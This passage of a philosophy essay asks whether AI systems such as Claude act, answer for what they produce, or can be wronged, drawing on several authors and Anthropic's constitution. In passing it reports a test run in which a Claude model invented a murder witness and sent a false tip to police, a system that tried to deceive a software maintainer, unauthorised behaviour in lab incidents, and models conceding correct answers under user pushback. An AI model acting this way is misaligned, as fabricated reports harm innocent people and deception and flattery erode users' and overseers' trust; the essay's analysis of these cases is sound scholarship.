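Rousse argues that current models fail these requirements. What a model learns in one conversation normally does not carry over to the next. When a user objects to a correct answer, the model often says that it was mistaken, which Rousse regards as a socially suitable reply and not as the withdrawal of a claim. That habit depends on how companies train their models, and it could change quickly. In October, Anthropic complained of nearly the opposite, that Claude kept going when it should have stopped. Persisting in a task is different from standing by a claim, but we wouldn't expect it from a model that gives in easily.

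These requirements for being answerable are too strict for action. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. He would struggle to keep lasting commitments, but he still acts. Rousse could agree, since he recognises forms of agency without reflection and thinks people often act this way.

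In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing the character it wants its general-access Claude models to have, and it uses the document in training. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, an earlier version listed separate principles, while the new one explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The constitution is much closer to a practical identity than a list of forbidden outputs would be, because it gives reasons that someone could accept or reject.

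Claude might endorse this identity even though Anthropic supplied it, just as people can endorse identities they didn't choose. The part about oversight doesn't rule this out either, since a junior surgeon may sincerely want a senior colleague to be able to stop her.

It is hard to tell endorsement from something that merely sounds like it. Barandiaran and Almendros describe one method of training on a constitution, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers in light of written principles, and engineers then train it to produce the revised answers. If training favours outputs that fit the constitution, we would expect the model to say that it agrees with the constitution whether or not it had endorsed anything.

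A strict upbringing raises a similar doubt about people, but a child also meets friends, books and disappointments that her parents didn't select, and sometimes she rejects what they taught her. A model would give better evidence of endorsement if it found, unprompted, a good reason against part of its constitution, kept to the rest, and did so consistently across many runs. Without such evidence, it is safer to say that the constitution describes an identity Claude was given.

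Even if the endorsement were convincing, the practical-identity account would have an awkward implication for the tip. Haiku 4.5 came out before the January constitution, but inventing a witness to a murder hardly fits any character that Anthropic would have wanted to give it. If an output is Claude's action only when it expresses that character, then the proofs are Claude's actions but the false tip is not. The smoker who disowns her craving raised the same problem, but in this case the answer would also be convenient for Anthropic.

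### What the system can do

Barandiaran and Almendros ask what kind of thing a language model is, regardless of how people see it. In their view, an agent has to produce or at least maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. Its norms have to come from that activity, so that some things are good or bad *for it*. It also has to be the main source of its interactions with its surroundings. Their standard example is a bacterium that builds its own membrane, needs sugar to keep doing so, and adjusts its swimming to reach that sugar. The last condition excludes a hospital patient being looked after by a nurse, because the nurse's care serves his goals but doesn't come from him.

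They argue that a language model depends on people and other machines to maintain it, has nothing at stake, and gets its standards of success from outside. In their view, it responds passively to a prompt by producing the next output, although they concede that added memory and tools make it somewhat less passive. They therefore reserve "action" for what agents do, call what machines do "operations", and use "task" for anything either could carry out. By these definitions, Claude didn't act when it filled in the form, but it did perform a task that a clerk might have performed.

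This verdict has the advantage of not depending on the police, Anthropic or whoever runs the spam folder. But it is less clear that action requires so much. The bacterium passes the test and the system that tried to deceive a software maintainer fails it, largely because only the bacterium keeps itself going. If a being that couldn't be damaged and didn't need to maintain itself took up painting, it would be strange to deny that moving its brush was an action.

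Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the painter maintains herself *as a painter* by painting, since they allow habits as well as metabolism to make something an agent. They say a language model does nothing similar, because its own activity doesn't affect it. That is mostly true of current models, but engineers could build a system whose outputs kept changing it, and it is hard to believe that this alone would turn its operations into actions.

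Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, require much less of an agent. They describe AI agents by their autonomy, their effect on their environment, the complexity of their goals and the range of things they can do, and they don't require mental states like a person's. A robot may find its way around a room without having beliefs about it like ours. By this standard, the system in the test run was fairly autonomous, since it came up with its own task as well as carrying it out.

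Leaving attributors out doesn't settle the question about Claude, because capacity theorists disagree about which capacities matter. But they can agree to investigate what happened by asking how the output would have varied with the circumstances, as we did with Vera's bid and her cramp. If a browser fault would have sent the form whatever the model's output, nothing like an action took place. If the story followed from the page and the submission followed from the task, the system controlled the output in something like the way a cat controls its leap. Even if we reserve the word "action" for more than that, the difference between the faulty browser and the completed task doesn't depend on anyone's attribution.

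### Acting, answering for it, and being wronged

Saying that Claude sent the tip doesn't settle whether Claude is to blame for it or whether we can wrong Claude, though some of the resistance to saying it comes from thinking that it might. Action, blame and the capacity to be wronged often occur separately. A cat that jumps onto the auctioneer's desk isn't to blame for it, but we could still be cruel to the cat. A newborn baby does very little, and we can wrong her terribly. A company can sign contracts and lose lawsuits without anyone worrying about its pain.

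Fourie separates moral agency from legal agency, which is the capacity to create rights and duties through one's actions. He also separates legal agency from legal personhood. A child, for example, is a legal person with rights but generally can't make a contract as an adult can. The law has long treated companies as persons without requiring them to have consciences, so it could give an AI system some legal standing without deciding whether the system is a moral agent. Fourie thinks this is worth considering because nobody has attributed the unauthorised behaviour in recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic to a particular agent, whether the company or the developers who set up the tests. The Philadelphia police, by contrast, said whose job it was to prevent such things.

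Schmitz and Bryson give a reason to doubt that legal standing for the system would achieve much. They argue that accountability depends on responding to penalties, and that people respond because they can suffer, have limited time and want to keep their jobs. A fine could not affect a test run that ended in July. Retraining changes how later runs behave, but it can work without getting anyone to see what was wrong, which is what McGeer's resentful friend wanted. Schmitz and Bryson therefore want clear lines of human accountability around AI systems, which they regard as "ordinary" agents, meaning active things without moral status. On this view, we can say both that Claude sent the tip and that Anthropic has to answer for it.

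Whether anyone can wrong Claude is a separate question. Rousse notes that many people think anything capable of experience is a *moral patient*, a being that others can wrong. He thinks today's language models are very unlikely to have the unity that experience involves. He also sees strong arguments that only living things have experiences, though he treats this as an open empirical question. But he takes seriously Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton's speculation that a system might one day be competent to answer for itself without experiencing anything, which would make it a moral agent but not a moral patient. Such a system could explain why it had sent a false tip, withdraw the tip and do better next time, but a company that retrained it against its protests would not wrong it.
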